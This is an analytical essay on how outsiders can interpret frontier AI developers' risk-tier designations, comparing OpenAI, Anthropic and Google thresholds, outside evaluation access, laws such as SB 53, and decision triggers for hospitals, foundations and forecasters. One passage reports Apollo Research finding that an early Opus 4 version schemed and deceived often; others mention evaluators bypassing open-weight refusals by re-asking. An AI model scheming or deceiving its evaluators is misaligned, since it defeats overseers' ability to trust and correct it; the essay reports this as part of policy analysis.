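| | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: CBRN-3, which requires ASL-3 | Google: CBRN uplift level 1, a CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic background in science or engineering | Actors with low to medium resources |
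| Help with what | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Reference scenarios in the same four fields, with added expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | The online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year | A world without generative AI |

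A model could greatly help a trained chemist with little money but give a beginner no useful help. It could then reach Google's threshold, which concerns resources, without reaching Anthropic's 2025 threshold or OpenAI's, which concern people with basic training. Helping a physics student obtain a radiological weapon would count toward Anthropic's threshold but not toward OpenAI's, because OpenAI has no threshold for radiological weapons.

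Anthropic's policy contained two versions of its threshold. In the summary, the model had to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. In the detailed appendix, the threshold was help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helped people produce a weapon but not deploy it would meet the appendix's wording but perhaps not the summary's.

Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. In practice, it kept a list of weapons-related abilities that would trigger stronger protections. It treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is reasonable because the list might help an attacker, but it means the public can read only a general description of the threshold.

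The problem grows with the number of companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. An official compiling a single register of dangerous models would have to choose one definition and assess each model against it, instead of copying the companies' labels.

### Who can test a model

None of the three frameworks gives an outside body the right to test a model. OpenAI will work with independent evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and the testing is "available and feasible". Google may engage outside parties "as needed". Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protections. About once a year, Anthropic also had to commission a review of whether it had followed its own procedures. These reviews were not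 meant to cover whether it had judged a model correctly.

Outside evaluators do get considerable access in practice. In a survey response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American AI safety institutes (the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and with the private organizations METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For o3, evaluators received both early versions and the final candidates for release. Access to the final candidates matters because training continues between versions, so a test of an early version may miss abilities that the product has. OpenAI also lets outside teams use their own methods, which makes it less likely that a flaw in OpenAI's tests will affect theirs.

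OpenAI reports the evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what appears there. It therefore matters whether evaluators can publish separately. The British institute and Irregular evidently could, since they published results less striking than the developers' own for Claude Mythos Preview and Astra. Neither case shows whether a government institute could announce that a company had put a model in the wrong tier.

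Developers sometimes publish an outside evaluator's objections. Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often, and Anthropic printed that advice in the system card. A commenter on Lovely's post praised the card but thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version. Outsiders learned of the alarming early result, but not whether Apollo had the same concerns about the released model.

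METR depends on AI developers more for access than for money. It states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It lists its work on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. The assessments it lists as having no company involvement are of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR needs the developer's cooperation for each assessment of a closed model, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even without a fee.

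OpenAI began a closer arrangement on November 16, 2026. Apollo, METR and two other research organizations, Goodfire and Transluce, will work as "embedded" assessors in a secure environment on its premises, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. The arrangement could give outsiders a much better view of the company than a short test before a launch. But the assessors' stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they could find that OpenAI's protections are weak without judging whether a model belongs at High or Critical.

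Anthropic's 2026 policy requires that, in some circumstances, outside experts examine its Risk Reports, with few or no redactions, and publish their criticism. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this, though it was running pilots. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. Of the three frameworks, this one comes closest to letting someone other than management call for an outside review. The reviewers would still depend largely on evidence that Anthropic had gathered.

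The evidence behind an announcement can have faults that only the company is in a position to notice. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but outsiders who had read only the earlier results could not have known that the scores might be too low.

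### What the law requires

Anthropic names three sets of rules under which governments have begun to make developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Under all three, the developer writes its own thresholds.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer may change its thresholds, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

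It is less clear which document the duty covers. OpenAI complies through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with but is separate from the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The GovAI researcher considers the separation unnecessary. The separation also makes things harder for outsiders, because the tiers in the announcements come from one document and the legal promises from another.

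SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from their models, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer could be fined for inventing test scores but probably not for interpreting ambiguous evidence leniently. The fine is small for companies valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, though a finding of dishonesty could do them much more harm.

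New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It allows penalties, including for false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027, after all the announcements discussed here.

The European code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to define tiers of risk, to send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and in many cases to have independent evaluators test the model. The public may see only a summary. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a serious deterrent to misleading officials, but it doesn't cover what the developer tells the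 press.

A public accusation under California's SB 53 shows how hard such rules are to apply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it was treating as High in cybersecurity. For models at that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, and the group argued that OpenAI had not met this requirement. OpenAI disputed the accusation, saying the requirement applied only to models that can also carry out long sequences of actions without human direction.

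The framework mentions that kind of autonomy when describing the risk but not when stating the safeguard, so each side can cite part of the text. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous passage, and a court or regulator would have to work out what the company had promised before deciding whether it had broken that promise.

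## Which decisions an announcement can support

Outside organizations can't control when a developer makes a designation, but they can decide beforehand how to respond. A foundation might resolve to move a tenth of its budget into defenses against engineered pathogens as soon as any developer reports a model at Critical in biology. This trigger works much like the if-then commitments in the developers' own frameworks. It lets the foundation make its decision before anyone is alarmed and benefit from tests it couldn't run itself.

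The argument for triggers has four premises:

1. The tier describes an ability that the organization's plan depends on.
2. The announcement comes early enough to act on.
3. The announcement is reliable enough for the action in question.
4. The announcement adds something to what the organization already knew.

If any of these is false, the organization should tie its plan to something else.

### Matching the tier to the plan

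An announcement that a model has reached a higher biology risk tier helps very little in forecasting when AI will automate research. A model can be good at explaining laboratory protocols to beginners and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run next on a new AI model. The two abilities tend to improve together, but forecasters can track general progress more directly with benchmarks or measurements of research speed.

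An announcement about biological risk also may not support every biosecurity decision. OpenAI's High tier concerns novices and known threats, so it is relevant to a plan to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a beginner from buying the genes of a known virus. The case for developing vaccines against viruses nobody has seen yet depends more on whether a model can help experts create new threats, which the Critical tier covers.

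A hospital could easily set its trigger too high. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity concerns hardened systems, while a hospital that runs old software with known flaws is vulnerable to much weaker models. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each take over a weakly defended simulated network, but a hospital waiting for the word "Critical" would have waited until September.

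### When acting on an announcement pays

How reliable an announcement must be depends on what an outsider would do in response. In the earlier illustrative figures, an outsider initially estimates a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A precautionary designation raises that estimate to 17%, and a demonstrated one raises it to 69%.

Suppose a hospital and a foundation would each lose $8 million if the announced ability is real and they have done nothing about it. The hospital can prevent its loss by spending $1 million on preparation, such as testing its backups and rehearsing emergency updates. The foundation can prevent its loss only by spending $5 million on a change of strategy that is hard to reverse, such as closing one program and hiring staff for another. On average, the hospital saves money by preparing if the chance that the ability is real is above 1 in 8 (12.5%), while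 the foundation saves money by changing strategy only if that chance is above 5 in 8 (62.5%).

| Estimate that the ability is real | Average loss averted | Hospital's net gain (spends 1) | Foundation's net gain (spends 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, before any announcement | 0.80 | −0.20 | −4.20 |
| 17%, after a precautionary designation | 1.36 | +0.36 | −3.64 |
| 69%, after a demonstrated designation | 5.52 | +4.52 | +0.52 |

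The precautionary designation justifies the hospital's preparation but falls far short of justifying the foundation's change of strategy. The demonstrated designation justifies that change, but only narrowly. If the developer's designations were wrong more often and the estimate reached only 40%, the foundation should keep its strategy.

An announcement changes a decision only when it moves the estimate past the break-even point. A precautionary designation raises the estimate from 10% to 17%, so it matters only for actions that cost between 0.80 and 1.36. If the hospital's preparation cost 0.5, it would be worth doing without waiting for an announcement. A demonstrated designation matters for many more decisions, because it affects any action that costs between 0.80 and 5.52.

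So far the example assumes that a real ability always leads to a loss. In practice, somebody must also use the model for an attack and get past its safeguards. If that happens half the time, the average loss from a real ability falls to 4, and the break-even points double to 25% and 125%. The hospital should then ignore the precautionary designation. The foundation should never change its strategy, because it would spend 5 to avert an average loss of 4.

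When a possible loss is very large, even a small chance of it can justify acting. If a defense against pandemics cost 1 and averted a loss of 1,000, it would be worth funding at a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss. A foundation that believes those figures should fund the defense without waiting for a developer's announcement.

The foundation can also wait. If it waits while the probability is 17% and then learns the truth, it will spend 5 only when that saves 8. It then gains 3 in 17 cases out of 100, or 0.51 on average, whereas acting at once loses 3.64 on average. Waiting is a mistake only if the harm might occur before the foundation learns the truth, or if the change takes so long that starting later would be useless.

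Waiting for a firmer finding works better in cybersecurity, where one can follow within weeks, than in biology, where one may never come. A biosecurity foundation that expects no second announcement could instead change its strategy in smaller steps, such as hiring one specialist or helping pay for a laboratory trial, while keeping its existing programs open.

### How an announcement becomes a deadline

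Anthropic reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. Most defenders lost little from this delay, because criminals could not use the model either unless they stole it. The delay matters more to a government that wants to know what AI can do inside the companies. If it had relied on the announcement, its information would have been six weeks out of date.

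Defenders have more reason to care about what happens after an announcement. Anthropic can restrict Mythos, and OpenAI can train Astra to refuse requests for exploits. Neither company can control an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download, run and modify. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up.

The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this gap by comparing the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. In 2025 the gap was mostly 6 to 10 months.

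Two other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, puts the gap at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an earlier estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research. The table adds each estimate to the date Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and to the date Astra was released.

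| Estimated gap | Open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview | Open-weight equivalent of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months (AISI) | August 7 to November 7, 2026 | January 3 to April 3, 2027 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | Late September 2026 | Late February 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | October 7 to November 7, 2026 | March 3 to April 3, 2027 |

A hospital that heard about Astra in September could therefore plan to finish preparing by early January to be cautious, and should assume it has until April at most.

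These dates are rough. They might be too early because, as AISI cautioned, the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved, which were among the largest it had seen. On the other hand, the estimates measure time between model releases, and Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release. Counting from the start of Mythos Preview's internal use would make its dates six weeks earlier.

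The safeguards on open-weight models do little to extend the deadline. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

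Attackers can also do damage with models less capable than Astra. When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw. In a study that Epoch AI published on October 29, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes in Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but a hospital that takes weeks to install updates was already exposed in October, regardless of the deadline for an equivalent of Astra.

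Funders of biosecurity shouldn't borrow these dates, because AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about others.

### How organizations responded

Outside organizations have mostly taken the kinds of action that require fewer resources. For example, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, responded to OpenAI's High designation of ChatGPT agent by publishing Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for making the designation without definitive evidence, then asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could detect attempted misuse.

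Teran correctly understood the announcement as a precaution. She also called the product "a significant leap forward" in AI capabilities, though the tests had shown little improvement over o3 in biology. Her questions were useful even if the model turns out to lack the ability, because asking a company about its safeguards takes almost no effort.

Responses to Mythos Preview depended on who had access to it. The British institute could test the model, and JPMorgan Chase could use it to look for flaws in its own systems. But according to CMS, which cites Politico, Anthropic largely left the EU out of its discussions, and it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had access.

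The law firm CMS noted that the Commission could apparently classify Mythos Preview as a model with systemic risk even without evaluating it, but thought this unlikely to be productive and expected the EU to be cautious. Caution seems right for an institution whose only evidence was a company's announcement and another government's tests. Demanding access to the model would have been a smaller step, and the result could have justified classifying it.

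The US administration's advance word of Astra's delay gave officials time to prepare, but it didn't give them an independent measurement of the model.

In late June, about eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, explained that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful offensive abilities from malicious users. They were responding to the spread of an ability across many models, so they did not need to wait for a company to put one model in a tier.

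In June, restricting Mythos was still giving defenders time, though not much. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model the British institute had tested, performed at best like Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was a large step beyond that. Uren's argument that open-weight progress had made the debate about restricting Mythos pointless was therefore premature.

### Why forecasters moved in November and not in August

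The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, updated its forecasts twice in the months when OpenAI was making its announcements about Astra and GPT-6.2. On August 16, nine days after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. The group had improved its methods by using two other kinds of evidence: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the companies' revenue.

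The forecasters were willing to change their minds. In AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the cybersecurity announcement had little bearing on the question they were asking.

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. That was much sooner than the group had expected in August, when even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

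The largest single reason was an outside estimate, by METR, that Anthropic was making research progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In August their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement can't have contributed, because it came a week later.

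A doubled pace is much stronger evidence than a good engineering assistant, as a calculation in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes clear. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
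2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which is close. But staff impressions can be badly wrong, as METR's own trial with programmers showed, and the second step simplifies by assuming that labor and computing matter equally.

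The forecasters relied heavily on METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At 1.3, the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) collects reactions from others who reconsidered their forecasts after METR's assessment, and from many skeptics.

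Even so, the group chose better evidence than a risk tier would have provided. METR had gone into the company and measured something close to what the forecast depends on.

### Questions to ask of any announcement

An outsider can test the premises behind a trigger with a few questions:

- Which ability does the threshold describe, and does the plan depend on it?
- Did the developer observe the ability, fail to rule it out, or predict it?
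- When did the ability appear, and when will the people who matter to the plan have it?
- Who outside the company checked the claim, and what could they see and publish?
- How much of this did the organization already know?
- What would the organization do in response, what would it cost, and could it undo it?

Anthropic's announcement of November 10, 2026, is a hard case for all of these decisions. The company wrote in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the filing and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

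Anthropic can meet this threshold if the pace of progress doubles or if it has a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. Forecasters and governments have plans that depend on whether the threshold has been met. A hospital's schedule for installing updates doesn't depend on it, and a program on engineered pathogens does only remotely.

Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on having observed the threshold being crossed. Its policy permits this because the threshold applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The claim is therefore a forecast, rather than a precautionary or demonstrated designation. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two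 statements are consistent, but a government that followed only system cards would have recorded the threshold as not met in the same week that Anthropic told investors it had been met.

It is hard to say whether the announcement came early or late. In the first version of the filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, which would make the announcement almost four months late. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. If those researchers were right, a determination based on expectations may have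 given outsiders some warning.

METR checked part of the evidence. In its public August report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. It could publish that result but not Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which the company had redacted. Outsiders therefore have a fairly good check on Anthropic's pace up to October and almost none on the prediction behind the November determination. Anthropic's liability to investors makes an invented claim unlikely, but a forecast with no named model, size or date is hard to disprove.

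Much of the announcement's substance was already public. On November 5, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A day later, Cotra argued that, on her reading of the policy, the company had already crossed its threshold. An outsider who had read both should have changed a forecast very little on November 10. METR had also used Anthropic's data, so the company's determination did not independently confirm METR's estimate.

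An outsider also can't assume that Anthropic will slow down. The company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and its policy no longer commits it to pause. It plans to strengthen security, test its models' alignment more systematically, record critical development work, and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by human and AI insiders.

The announcement justifies inexpensive, reversible steps by a government. It could ask to see the redacted forecasts under secure conditions and train staff to understand them. A law that stopped companies from training more capable models would need stronger support than a company's expectation. The obvious place to look for it is the evidence that METR saw but could not publish.
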